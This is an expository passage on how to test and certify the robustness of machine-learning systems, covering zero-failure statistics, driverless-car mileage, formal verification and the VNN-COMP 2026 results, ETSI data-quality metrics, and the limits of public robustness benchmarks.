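Some pass marks concern failures so rare that a tester hopes to see none. If a system fails with probability p on each independent trial, the probability of no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for n gives

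n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p,

because the natural logarithm of 20 is almost exactly 3. Read the other way, n trials without a failure show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n. Statisticians know this as the rule of three.

| Highest failure rate claimed | Trials needed without a failure |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | about 300 |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 30,000 |

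Drug researchers use the same rule when a trial records no cases of a side effect. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thoroughly the researchers looked, how many patients they studied and for how long. Thoroughness matters just as much for the classifier. If nobody rechecks the X-rays it calls healthy, 3,000 X-rays without a reported miss don't show that its miss rate is low.

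*Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers* (2024) considers developers who have already calibrated a system aiming to pass a zero-failure test. A pneumonia classifier can pass a zero-miss test by flagging nearly everyone, so the test also needs a limit on false alarms. Patel and Jung found the same trade-off in car detection. After conditions changed, the thresholds that kept wrong detections within the limit did so by rejecting most of the correct ones.

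A zero-failure test is the cheapest way to support a given claim, but a single failure ends it. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* allows for some failures. For a small failure rate p̂ and a margin of error d, *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) gives the number of trials as

n ≥ (z/d)² p̂,

where z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. Suppose the permitted failure rate is 1% and the developers expect a true rate of half that. With p̂ and d both at 0.5%, the formula requires about 770 trials, against 300 for the zero-failure test. Even then the system has only about an even chance of passing, because any observed rate above 0.5% pushes the interval over the limit.

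Someone therefore has to decide how often a good system may fail the test and how often a bad one may pass. *Outline of an Independent Systematic Blackbox Test for ML-based Systems* (2024) works through a plan for an assumed failure rate of 5%, with 9,326 tests and at most 513 failures, or 5.5%. A simple calculation shows that a system with a true failure rate of 5% would pass about 99% of the time, one at 5.5% about half the time and one at 6% about 2% of the time. A standard that gave only the 5% figure would leave the tester to choose the number of tests and how many failures to allow.

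### The miles a driverless fleet must cover

The best-known application of this arithmetic is to driverless cars. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the American research organisation RAND, calculates how far a fleet would have to drive to demonstrate its safety through road driving alone. The benchmark is the American death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles in 2013. Dividing 3 by that rate gives 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

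That is the minimum, for a fleet that kills nobody. Kalra and Paddock also calculated the distance for two harder tasks, and repeated the exercise for injuries and crashes, which are far more common:

| What the fleet must show, with 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than the human rate, with no failures | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
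| Its own rate, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate 20% below the human rate, with an 80% chance of detecting this | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

To estimate a death rate to within 20%, a tester needs to observe (1.96/0.2)² ≈ 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles at the human rate. If the cars are only 5% safer than people, detecting the improvement takes 215 billion miles.

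The required mileage also depends on the confidence level. Kalra and Paddock note that the car industry sometimes accepts 50% for vehicle components. At that level, the first figure for deaths would fall from 275 million miles to about 64 million, with no change in the cars.

The calculation assumes that every mile carries the same small, independent risk. In practice, the risk varies from mile to mile, and the software changes during the test. If each new release counts as a new system, a company that updates its cars every few months never finishes the test. Kalra and Paddock also treat the human death rate as known and fixed, although it fell from 1.73 to 1.09 per 100 million miles between 1994 and 2013. They describe their figures as optimistic for this reason.

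Fleets now drive far more miles than a hundred cars would. Waymo, the largest American robotaxi operator, reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, almost exactly the distance in the first cell of the table. But it counts deaths together with serious injuries, so its figures do not test the claim about deaths. In this combined category, it reports 95% fewer crashes than human drivers would have had, or roughly 3 where the benchmark implies 58. An exact 95% confidence interval around 3 runs from about 0.6 to 8.8, far below 58. Kalra and Paddock's estimate of billions of miles was for rarer events and a much smaller improvement, so the two results are compatible.

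Before the cars carry passengers, Waymo uses its own safety case, a structured argument with supporting evidence, to decide whether a software release is safe enough. It then checks that decision against the crash record, rather than using the comparison as a pass mark.

Another way to reduce the distance a car must be driven is to count evidence from before the road test. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) does this with conservative Bayesian inference. The developers state how confident they are, from simulation and engineering analysis, that the car already meets a demanding goal, and the method then makes the most pessimistic assumptions consistent with that statement. In the simplest case, suppose the goal is a death rate 100 times lower than the human rate. If the developers start with 90% confidence that the car meets it, about 69 million miles without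 a death are enough to be 95% sure that the car is no worse than a human driver. If they start at 50%, they need about 273 million miles, almost as many as without the earlier evidence. Because the result depends so heavily on the starting confidence, an assessor has to be able to check where that figure came from.

### Errors that produce a false pass

In the worked example, a provider that drops the portable machine from the test after seeing its 62% score raises its average to 88.75% and its worst case to 86%, so it passes the 80% mark under either rule. Adding easy conditions also raises the average. Five trivial perturbations with scores of 94% would lift it from 83.4% to 88.7%, with the portable machine still included.

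The workflow in TR 24029-1 makes this possible. If the system misses its objective, the tester returns to an earlier step and may modify the metrics. A team may have good reasons to do so, for example if the test images turn out to be mislabelled. But repeated attempts make it likely that a system will pass by chance. Suppose the true accuracy under one perturbation is 86% and the pass mark is 87%. On a fresh sample of 1,000 images, the classifier passes about one time in five. Over five such attempts, its chance of passing at least once is about two in three.

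TR 24029-1 also describes the remedy, a written testing protocol, which it compares to the plan for a clinical investigation. If the provider gives the auditor the protocol before the test and reports every run, the auditor can see what changed. Adding a perturbation later is harmless as long as the original ones stay in the results.

Correlated samples make a test look larger than it is. The interval of two points around 88% assumes 1,000 independent images. If they come from 200 patients with five images each, a classifier that misreads one image of a patient will often misread the others. With m images per patient and a correlation r between their results, the effective sample size is

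n / (1 + (m − 1)r).

For m = 5 and r = 0.5, the 1,000 images give about as much information as 333 independent images, and the margin of error grows from 2.0 to 3.5 percentage points. Applying five perturbations to the same 1,000 images does not produce 5,000 independent results either.

Patel and Jung examined this problem in two widely used driving datasets, KITTI and nuScenes, where consecutive frames of a recording show nearly the same street and cars. When they counted frames as independent, the data were sufficient to show that some thresholds broke their limit at long distance or in rain. They then counted whole recordings instead, because frames from the same recording are not independent, and neither dataset was large enough to show that the software met any of the target limits. By the rule of three, showing that software meets a 5% limit takes at least 60 independent recordings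 in each condition, however many frames they contain.

An average can also be high when the system fails for one group. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 blurred X-rays come from patients with a pacemaker, and the classifier gets 52 of them right. If it gets 828 (92%) of the other 900 right, overall accuracy is still 88%. For unbalanced data, TR 24029-1 recommends a macro-average, which gives the score for each diagnosis equal weight. The same calculation for the two patient groups gives 72%. The draft also requires the tester to compare the result for each part of the domain with that part's own threshold, and to justify how they divided the domain.

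Testing more groups makes it more likely that at least one will score badly by chance. If a classifier's true accuracy is 88% in each of 20 groups of 1,000 images, the lowest observed score will typically be about 86%. A worst-case rule should allow for this, for instance by using wider intervals when it covers more groups.

Small groups cause the opposite problem. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a guide to drug-safety evidence, applies the rule of three to subgroups, such as those defined by age or sex, as well as to whole trials, dividing three by the number of patients in the subgroup. A classifier that makes no errors on 3,000 X-rays has an error rate below about 0.1%, but if only 60 of the X-rays were of patients with pacemakers, the test shows only that its error rate for those patients is below about 5%.

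## Proving robustness with formal methods

A classifier that passes 3,000 tests can still fail on the next image. Formal methods try to rule this out by proving that a stated property holds for every input in a set. There are too many inputs to test one by one. If each pixel of a 100-by-100 X-ray can stay the same or become one grey level lighter or darker, there are 3^10,000 possible images, a number with 4,772 digits.

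### What ISO/IEC 24029-2 requires

The second part of ISO/IEC's 24029 series, *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2023), covers formal methods. Unlike the first part, it is an International Standard and contains requirements. In the process it describes, the assessor builds a mathematical model of the system, states the requirement mathematically, and uses a formal method to check whether the model meets the requirement. The check produces a proof, a counterexample (an input in the set being checked that violates the requirement), or no conclusion.

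The second step is the most demanding for whoever writes the claim. The assessor must define the domain by clear attributes and, for a claim of stability, also give the range of outputs and the property expected. "The diagnosis of this X-ray stays the same if no pixel changes by more than 1% of full brightness" meets this requirement, but "The classifier is robust to noise" is too vague. In the notation of the first section, the assessor has to write down T, the set of changes. Anyone who compares two networks must use the same task, domain and objective for both.

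ISO/IEC describe four kinds of property:

- Stability, or unchanged output, is the property that the standard recommends for classifiers.
- Sensitivity is how much the output varies, usually checked against a threshold. It suits networks that predict a number.
- Relevance ranks the inputs by their influence. For the pneumonia classifier, the pixels inside the lungs should matter more than a label identifying the machine. Experts may disagree about which rankings are acceptable, and the standard suggests a vote.
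- Reachability concerns a sequence of actions, such as whether an aircraft's controller can ever steer it into a collision.

The note to the definition of sensitivity describes a more sensitive network as less likely to respond to informative changes. This appears to be backwards, so the definition is better quoted without the note.

The standard also distinguishes local properties, which cover inputs close to one test input, from global properties, which cover all possible inputs. Local properties are easier to state, but a proof about one patient's X-ray does not extend to another patient's.

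The third step can use four groups of techniques. Solvers turn the network and the property into equations and inequalities and search for an input that breaks the property. Abstract interpretation passes a whole set of inputs through the network together, approximating the set with a simple, slightly larger shape that contains it. This is faster than using a solver but more often inconclusive. Reachability analysis tracks how the network and a model of its surroundings change over time. Model checking explores the states a system can enter and suits networks that keep a memory of earlier inputs.

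### A proof worked by hand

Consider a network with two inputs and the score

s = 2·ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂),

where ReLU leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. The system answers "A" when s exceeds 0.4. For the input (0.5, 0.2) the score is 0.8, so the answer is "A". The property to prove is that the answer stays "A" when each input moves by up to 0.1.

Interval arithmetic, the simplest form of abstract interpretation, tracks the lowest and highest value of each quantity:

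1. x₁ lies between 0.4 and 0.6, and x₂ between 0.1 and 0.3.
2. x₁ − x₂ lies between 0.1 and 0.5, so the first term lies between 0.2 and 1.0.
3. The second term lies between 0.1 and 0.3.
4. s therefore lies between 0.3 and 1.3.

The lower bound of 0.3 is below 0.4, so the result is inconclusive. The bound is too pessimistic because it uses x₂ = 0.3 in the first term and x₂ = 0.1 in the second, and no input has both values. An exact analysis avoids this. Both ReLUs receive positive numbers throughout the set, so the score simplifies to

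s = 2(x₁ − x₂) + x₂ = 2x₁ − x₂.

Its lowest value, at (0.4, 0.3), is 0.5. That is above 0.4, which proves the property.

If each input may move by 0.15, the set includes the point (0.35, 0.35). The score there is 0 + 0.35 = 0.35, so the system no longer answers "A". This point is a counterexample, and anyone can check it with one line of arithmetic.

The standard also lets testers ask how large a stable set can be. If each input moves by up to d, the lowest score is 0.8 − 3d, so the property holds for any d below about 0.133. Interval arithmetic gives a looser lower bound of 0.8 − 5d, so it can prove the property only for d up to 0.08.

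Random testing could easily miss the failure at 0.15. The inputs that break the property fill one corner of the square, about 1/144 of its area, so 100 random tests would miss them all about half the time. With thousands of input variables instead of two, such a corner can be a far smaller share of the space.

Modern verifiers combine quick bounds with splitting. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) describes how the leading methods express each bound as a linear function of the original inputs, which preserves the link between the two uses of x₂. If the bounds are still too loose, the verifier divides the problem and bounds each part separately. In the example, cutting the range of x₂ at 0.2 and 0.25 lets plain interval arithmetic succeed, with lower bounds of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.45 on the three parts.

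A verifier can also split on whether a ReLU's input is positive or negative. Each split doubles the number of cases, so 300 undecided ReLUs could require checking up to 2^300. Verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete, so no known method solves every instance quickly.

### Results of the 2026 verification competition

Researchers have compared verifiers every year since 2020 in a competition called VNN-COMP. Each case consists of a network, a property and a time limit, and the organisers run all the tools on cloud machines of equal cost. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that the winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 cases in the main track, or 94%, finding 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Vibecheck, which its developers built in two months with an AI coding assistant, came second with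 3,108 cases solved.

The 94% depends heavily on one tiny network type, a sentence filter that supplies almost a third of the cases. Without it, the winner's share is 91%. The results vary much more between tasks:

| Task | Parameters in the network | Time limit per case | Solved by the winner | Of these, proofs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence filter | 4,000 | 20 seconds | 1,080 of 1,080 | 418 |
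| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 116 seconds | 186 of 186 | 139 |
| Remaining life of aircraft parts | 60,000–262,000 | about 6 minutes on average | 62 of 62 | 45 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 100 seconds | 123 of 200 | 123 |
| Traffic signs | 0.9–1.8 million | up to 480 seconds | 36 of 45 | 0 |
| Everyday objects (CIFAR-100) | 2.5–3.8 million | 100 seconds | 160 of 200 | 127 |
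| Photographs (VGG16) | 138 million | 20 minutes on average | 18 of 18 | 18 |

Network size alone is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. The winner proved every property of VGG16, but some of those cases alter only a few pixels. The vision transformers are about 2,000 times smaller but much harder to verify, partly because the organisers of that set removed the easy cases. Transformers also use self-attention, in which each part of the input affects the weight given to the others, and ISO/IEC call those layers the hardest part to verify.

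Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer cases. This result is somewhat suspect because almost none of the cases have known counterexamples, so a faulty verifier that declared everything proved would get a perfect score. ACT also gave ten wrong answers elsewhere in the competition.

A standard that accepts such results should specify how to count inconclusive ones. With the winner's transformer results, a provider could report that it had proved 100% of properties by leaving out the 77 unsolved cases, but the figure for all cases is 61.5%.

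Developers can train networks to be easier to verify, but this lowers their accuracy. One CIFAR-10 classifier in Ladner and colleagues' report, trained for pixel changes of up to 2/255 of the full range, labels 83.5% of test images correctly. For 66.0% of the images, a verifier can also prove that the label stays correct under any such change. When the developers trained the same design for changes four times as large, the figures fell to 57.2% and 35.5%.

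### How far this is from deployed systems

A pneumonia classifier with a few million parameters is roughly the size these tools can handle when checking faint changes to one image at a time. But the CIFAR images are only 32 pixels wide, and a usable X-ray is far larger.

Large language models are far too large for current formal verification methods. The biggest open ones have around a trillion parameters or more, over ten million times as many as the competition's vision transformers. Memory is one obstacle, because the usual software has to fit the network and its bounds on a single graphics processor. Vorobyov and Ilyushin almost halved the peak memory by splitting one large layer between two processors, but in deeper networks this made the bounds too loose to be useful. A second method kept the bounds exact but saved less memory.

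The closest attempts use GPT-2, a 2019 language model whose smallest version has 124 million parameters. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) certifies its next-word prediction for 90% of tested samples when the numbers representing the words change by 0.002. The method relies partly on calibration against sampled attacks, so the result is weaker than a strict proof. The changes are also unlike anything a user does, since replacing a word usually changes those numbers much more. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) replaces one small mechanism inside GPT-2 with a simple program and proves properties of the replacement over 1,280 prompts, but does not verify the original model.

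### What a proof leaves out

A proof covers only the changes in the stated set, which is often very small. One of the competition's tasks concerns a robot's camera that moves by about a hundredth of a millimetre. The winner solved 99 of the task's 100 cases, but these results don't cover larger movements, such as those caused by the robot bumping into a table. The second hospital has a similar problem, because nobody knows how to specify the exact set of images that a portable X-ray machine could produce.

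A partial solution is to train a second network to imitate the change and then verify both networks together. The competition includes such a task with slanted handwritten digits, and several tools solved all 72 cases. A provider could try this with images from portable machines, but the proof would cover only images that the second network can generate. It would not cover a patient slumped to one side if the network had never learned to reproduce that posture.

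The specification can also be wrong. Suppose an engineer wants to let each pixel change by 1% of full brightness and writes 0.01, but the network's inputs run from 0 to 255. The proof then covers changes of up to a hundredth of a grey level. An ordinary image file stores only whole grey levels, so the proof, though correct, covers only the original image and is useless. Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026) found that the first version of the competition's format for writing specifications lacked a precise syntax and an exact meaning, and they supplied both in *VNN-LIB 2.0*.

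The model in the proof may also differ from the software that runs. Most verifiers treat numbers as exact reals, whereas computers round them. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) gives the example of SoftSign, a function used in some networks that never decreases in exact arithmetic but sometimes does in 32-bit arithmetic. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) fooled every verifier they tested by building networks that detect the order or precision of the computer's calculations and change their behaviour in response. A developer is unlikely to build such a network by accident, but a buyer who doesn't trust the supplier should insist that the proof match the software and hardware in use.

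Verifiers contain bugs too. In the 2026 competition, eight of the 13 tools gave at least one wrong answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample. The winner had one such result and Vibecheck had none. An auditor can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but must trust the tool that reports a proof. Ladner and colleagues hope eventually to require proofs that a separate program can check. Until then, a standard could require two independently written verifiers to agree.

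Finally, a proof about a network doesn't cover the rest of the system. The competition's sentence filter receives 30 numbers that a much larger language model has computed from a sentence. The proofs cover only the filter, so they don't show that the numbers for a new rewording of the sentence will fall inside the verified range. Similarly, a proof about the pneumonia classifier would not rule out a scanner labeling images with the wrong patient's name, or a radiologist ignoring the alarms.

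### Small components with few inputs

These objections are much weaker for a small network that controls something dangerous. ACAS Xu consists of 45 networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each has 300 neurons and five inputs that describe the state of the aircraft. Engineers can state the ranges of those inputs that matter in flight, so a proof can cover a large part of the real operating conditions, whereas a proof for an X-ray covers only faint variations of that one image.

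Testing is also least practical where failures must be extremely rare. By the rule of three, showing that fewer than one input in a billion causes a failure takes about three billion trials with no failures. A proof covers every input in the set, including those that random tests miss and an attacker would look for.

Formal verification has also become more practical. The first attempts to verify the ACAS Xu properties took between seconds and days, and some never finished. In 2026, three tools solved all 186 cases within the limit of 116 seconds per case. In 47 cases they found a counterexample, which gives engineers a specific input to investigate before the network is used in flight.

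Collins Aerospace, which makes aircraft equipment, contributed the task of estimating the remaining life of parts because aviation authorities expect strong evidence before they approve such software. The properties to be checked include monotonicity, which means the estimate should move in only one direction as certain readings change. A maintenance engineer can understand that requirement and judge whether it is right. Several tools settled all 62 cases, proving the property in 45 and finding counterexamples in 17.

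A standards committee could therefore require proofs for small control networks whose inputs have physical meanings and known ranges, and also ask for tests of the complete system. For the pneumonia classifier, a proof of robustness to slight changes in brightness would be a reasonable addition, but the hospital would learn more from testing the classifier on a few hundred X-rays taken on its own portable machines.

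## Checking standards against public benchmarks

A standard for measuring robustness can be clearly written and still produce misleading numbers. A committee can look for this problem in three ways before it publishes:

- **Trial on data.** Someone applies the metric to real datasets or systems, to see whether they can calculate it and whether the result makes sense.
- **Comparison between laboratories.** Several laboratories apply the same text to the same system and compare their results.
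- **Comparison with benchmarks.** A benchmark is a shared set of tasks and scoring rules on which people can compare systems. If classifiers that do well under the standard do badly on an established benchmark for the same property, at least one of the two is measuring something else.

It is unclear whether any standards body has completed any of these checks for a robustness standard. Outsiders cannot run them on the planned European robustness standard because no draft has been published. A lack of generally accepted metrics is holding back technical standards on AI testing, according to *Metrological foundations for benchmarking the performance of Artificial Intelligence*, a research topic set in 2025 by EURAMET, the association of European measurement institutes. The clearest recent example of a trial on data comes from a related subject, data quality.

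### ETSI's trial of its data quality metrics

ETSI, the European Telecommunications Standards Institute, is one of three European standards organisations, with CEN and CENELEC. Its technical report *Development and identification of Data Quality Metrics*, published in May 2026, defines 18 metrics for the data that developers use to build and test AI. According to Markovic's *18 ways to check whether data can be trusted for AI* (2026), the working group also built an open-source tool that scores any dataset against these metrics.

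The metrics measure properties of data, not the robustness of a system. An archive of chest X-rays from fixed scanners could be complete, correctly labelled and free of duplicates, and a pneumonia classifier trained on it could still fail on images from portable machines. The coverage metric could reveal this gap only if the assessor had listed portable machines among the categories the archive should contain.

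The group tried 17 of the 18 metrics on two public datasets, leaving out only lineage. One dataset, from NASA, has 20,631 rows of sensor readings from 100 aircraft engines as they wear out. The other has 32,561 records from the 1994 US census database, which researchers use to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. The main results include:

| Metric | Dataset | Result | What the group counted |
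|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Engines | 100% | no missing values |
| Accuracy | Engines | 100% | 192 readings from one sensor, all within the expected range |
| Timeliness | Engines | 99.4% | readings that arrive within 100 milliseconds |
| Traceability | Engines | 75% | three of four required items in the documentation |
| Completeness | Census | 99.1% | 4,262 missing values out of 455,854 |
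| Representation bias | Census | 0.36 | share of women with high incomes divided by the share of men |
| Anonymity | Census | 100% risk | smallest group sharing the same age, race, sex and country: one person |
| Confidentiality | Census | 0% | sensitive fields in plain text |

The trial showed that many of the metrics need information from outside the dataset, which ETSI would not have learned from the formulas alone. Calculating the accuracy of the census incomes requires a source such as tax records, and calculating timeliness requires a log of when each reading arrived. ETSI can take this into account in its planned technical specification and test methods for the metrics.

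The trial is weaker as evidence that the metrics work. The engine data come from a simulation, so it is unsurprising that no values are missing. The data also have no arrival times, so the group simulated network delays with an average of 50 milliseconds and a standard deviation of 20 milliseconds. About 0.6% of such delays exceed 100 milliseconds, so the timeliness score follows from the group's own assumptions and contains no information about the engines.

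The score for representation bias doesn't measure what most people would call under-representation. ETSI treats a ratio below 0.8 as a possible sign of bias, but 0.36 may simply reflect what men and women earned at the time. Only 10,771 of the 32,561 records (33%) are of women, and copying each of those records once would raise women's share to almost half without changing the ratio.

A robustness committee could run the same kind of trial on a few existing products. It would need access to the products and to images taken under changed conditions, which are harder to get than two public files.

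### Whether two laboratories get the same number

The ETSI report contains an error that a second laboratory might have caught. The group measured accuracy by checking whether readings from "Sensor 2" stay between 640 and 645, and said this sensor measures the temperature at the fan inlet. But the report's description of the dataset places sensor 1 at the fan inlet and sensor 2 at the outlet of the low-pressure compressor. Sensor 2 reads about 642, which gives an accuracy of 100%. Sensor 1 reads 518.67 in every row, so a laboratory that chose the sensor by its description instead of its number would report 0%. The report also gives the range in degrees Celsius in one clause and in degrees Rankine, an American engineering scale, in another.

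Measurement scientists have a routine method for finding such problems, set out in the ISO 5725 series. Several laboratories follow the same written procedure, and a statistician separates two sources of variation:

s_R² = s_r² + s_L²

Here s_r is the spread when one laboratory repeats its own test, s_L is the spread between laboratories, and s_R is the total. Two laboratories' results should differ by more than about 2.8 × s_R only one time in 20.

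Suppose a draft standard calls for testing the pneumonia classifier under "moderate motion blur". Five laboratories each write their own blurring software and report drops in accuracy of 4, 6, 7, 9 and 14 percentage points. The total spread s_R is 3.8 points. If each laboratory's repeated tests vary by only one point, nearly all of the spread comes from differences between laboratories. Two laboratories could easily disagree by ten points. If the standard allows a drop of at most 7.5 points, the classifier passes at three laboratories and fails at two, and providers would soon learn to use one of the three where it passes.

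More images would not reduce the spread much, since sampling error is only a small part of it. The committee would have to define the blur exactly or supply the software. Supplying the images too would make the laboratories agree almost perfectly, but developers could then obtain the images and tune their products to them.

### How three public benchmarks work

Benchmark designers usually accept that risk and publish both data and code. Tamponi and colleagues name RobustBench as a benchmark for deliberate attacks and WILDS as one for distribution shift. A third well-known benchmark, ImageNet-C, uses photographs with simulated damage.

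RobustBench is a public ranking of image classifiers under attack. Its best-known list uses CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten classes. An attacker with full access to the model may change each colour value by up to 8/255 of its range, which is hard for a person to see. The evaluator runs AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks. Three use the model's internal calculations, and the fourth uses only its outputs. The score is robust accuracy, the share of test images that the model classifies correctly without an attack and under all four. A classifier trained without defences scores about 0%.

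**ImageNet-C** takes the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and applies 15 types of corruption at five strengths each. They include three kinds of noise, four kinds of blur, snow, fog and heavy file compression. Developers are supposed not to train on these corruptions. For each type c, the score adds up the model's error rates E over the five strengths s and divides by the same sum for AlexNet, a network from 2012:

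CE_c = (Σ_s E_s,c) / (Σ_s E_s,c for AlexNet)

The average over the 15 types, as a percentage, is the mean corruption error. AlexNet scores 100 by definition, and lower is better.

**WILDS** uses naturally occurring shifts in data. In one of its ten tasks, developers train a classifier to detect tumours in tissue slides from three hospitals, then test it on slides from a different hospital. Other tasks test models on satellite images from regions and years not used in training, or on pictures from new wildlife cameras. Some tasks score performance on the worst group instead of the average. In a task on toxic online comments, the first standard model was about 92% accurate overall but only 56% accurate for the worst group, defined by the identity a comment mentions and whether the comment is toxic.

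The scores have changed a great deal since the benchmarks appeared:

| Benchmark | Score | Around launch | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| RobustBench, CIFAR-10 | robust accuracy of the best model | about 66% (end of 2020) | about 75% (2024) |
| ImageNet-C | mean corruption error; lower is better | about 77 for a common network, ResNet-50 (2019) | below 30 for the best models (2023) |
| WILDS, tumour task | accuracy at the unseen hospital | about 70% for a standard model (2021) | above 90% for the best models (2023) |

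The later figures are already old for this field, and newer models may have beaten them, but they still show how robustness improved over time. Robustness to deliberate attack improved slowly, even though CIFAR-10 is an easy task without an attacker. Robustness to simulated damage and to a new hospital improved much faster, largely because developers started with bigger networks already trained on far more images.

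The ImageNet-C scores also need careful interpretation because they combine gains in accuracy on clean images with gains in robustness to corruption. When the benchmark appeared, ResNet-50 made far fewer errors than AlexNet on both clean and corrupted photographs, but corruption increased the two networks' error rates by about the same amount. ResNet-50 would therefore have shown a large improvement over AlexNet under a standard with an absolute pass mark, but almost none under a standard that limits the drop in accuracy caused by corruption.

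In the WILDS tumour task, accuracy at the new hospital varied by several percentage points between training runs that differed only in their random seed. Whether a model meets an accuracy threshold can therefore depend on the seed used to train it.

To compare a standard with one of these benchmarks, a committee could score about 30 classifiers on both and see whether the rankings agree. In 2020, Rohan Taori and colleagues made a similar comparison between two kinds of benchmark, using 204 ImageNet models. They found that, after allowing for each model's ordinary accuracy, robustness to simulated corruption often predicted little or nothing about robustness to natural changes. A robustness standard that relied on simulated blur could therefore agree well with ImageNet-C and still be a poor predictor of performance at the second hospital. The tumour task in WILDS would be a much better comparison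 for that purpose.

### Why measured resistance to attack is often too high

A test can find some inputs that fool a classifier, but it can't show that there are no others, so robust accuracy measured under any set of attacks is an upper limit on the true figure. Adding an attack can lower the measured accuracy but never raise it. A formal proof gives a lower limit, and the true figure is between the two.

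This gap embarrassed much of the field around 2017 and 2018. Researchers published many defences with impressive scores, and others soon reduced most of those scores, often to nearly zero. In 2018, Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner examined nine defences from a single leading conference and defeated six completely and one partly.

The defences that failed had mostly blocked the attack algorithm without fixing the classifier:

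1. A typical attack calculates the gradient, which indicates how a small change to each pixel would affect the error, and moves the pixels in the worst direction.
2. A defence might round every pixel to one of a few grey levels before classification. A tiny change then usually has no effect at all, so the gradient is zero.
3. The attack has no direction to follow and stops. The tester records the image as correctly classified under attack.
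4. A different attacker replaces the rounding step with a smooth approximation when calculating the gradient, and finds an altered image that fools the original classifier.

The developers need not have intended to deceive anyone, since they ran a respected attack and reported that it failed. Tamponi and colleagues cite evidence that weak training data can also make a model look more robust than it is when tested with weaker attacks. They count Projected Gradient Descent, one of the methods listed in the ISO/IEC draft, among these weaker attacks. Using several attacks does not give much protection either. The kidney-cancer team in their comparison used six, but one of them, AutoAttack, already contains versions of three of the others.

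RobustBench reduces these errors by excluding some kinds of defence that its attacks cannot assess fairly, such as models that behave randomly. It also accepts results from attacks that researchers design against a particular model, and lowers the model's score if those attacks succeed.

A standard that names one fixed attack has neither safeguard. Suppose it requires 70% robust accuracy under the named attack, and a provider's classifier gets 80%. A year later someone publishes an attack that reduces the classifier's accuracy to 15%. The classifier still conforms, and the provider can still advertise this. Developers also have a commercial reason to defend against only the named attack, because that is usually easier than stopping every attack.

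Dropping the fixed test would make the result depend on the tester's skill, and two laboratories would rarely agree. A better standard would name a minimum set of attacks, so that every system has one comparable score, and also require the assessor to try at least one attack aimed at the system's specific defence. The lowest score would count. The provider would also have to keep the tested version available for retesting when a stronger attack appeared.

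Natural perturbations, such as bad weather, are less of a problem because nobody chooses them to exploit a classifier's weaknesses, although developers can still tune their products to a published list of corruptions.

### Criticisms of benchmarks and the replies

The Joint Research Centre's *AI benchmarking* (2025) reports a review of about 110 studies and lists nine reasons for caution. The most serious for a standards committee is that many benchmarks do not measure what their designers claim, and some have no clear definition of what they are supposed to measure. The review also criticises the commercial origins of many benchmarks and a competitive culture in which high scores matter more than understanding the system.

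The objection about what benchmarks measure is hard to answer in general, but benchmarks can still support narrow claims. RobustBench gives good evidence of how well models handle small pixel changes to small photographs. Citing it as proof of "robustness" is misleading if a company doesn't say what its model is robust to. Similarly, results on holiday photographs with snow and fog are poor evidence of how a model will handle X-rays. A hospital would need a test that varies exposure, patient position and type of scanner.

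Another common complaint is that benchmarks become saturated. Once the best models all score 99%, a benchmark no longer separates them, and the Joint Research Centre warns that it is hard for benchmarks to keep pace with the models. Saturation is a serious problem for ranking models but much less of one for setting a pass mark. The safety test for plugs is still useful even though most plugs on sale pass it. A committee could use a saturated benchmark as a minimum requirement, provided that systems that fail it are worse and the high scores are genuine.

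Benchmark scores can be misleading if test data has leaked into a model's training data. The CIFAR-10 and ImageNet images have been public for well over a decade, so training data collected from the internet may include them with their labels. Even without a leak, researchers who choose between designs by their benchmark scores gradually fit those designs to the test.

In 2019, Benjamin Recht and colleagues published an experiment in which they built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, following the original procedures as closely as they could. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet. The models that had done best on the old images generally did best on the new ones too, so the benchmarks were still useful for comparing products. They are less reliable for setting a pass mark, since a product that scored 90% on the old images might score 80%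 on new ones. The experiment also predates today's models, which are trained on far larger datasets.

The Joint Research Centre recommends clear documentation, defined tasks and metrics, and benchmarks that change over time to prevent gaming and leaks. A changing test makes a standard harder to apply because results from different years are no longer comparable. As a compromise, the standard could cite a dated edition of the benchmark, and the benchmark's maintainers could run the old and new editions together once on the same systems. An independent laboratory could also test products on request with a secret set of images, though outsiders would have to trust it.

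Tamponi and colleagues think benchmarks can help establish initial trust in a system before it is used, but warn that they may not reflect changes in the data. They suggest supplementing benchmarks with tests in regulatory sandboxes, under real or nearly real conditions.

### What the Commission has done about benchmarks

Article 15 of the AI Act gives the Commission a weak duty to encourage benchmarks. The duty applies only "as appropriate", has no deadline and does not require anyone to produce a benchmark. The Commission is supposed to work with bodies such as metrology institutes, which specialise in measurement, but the Act does not specify who should build or maintain a benchmark.

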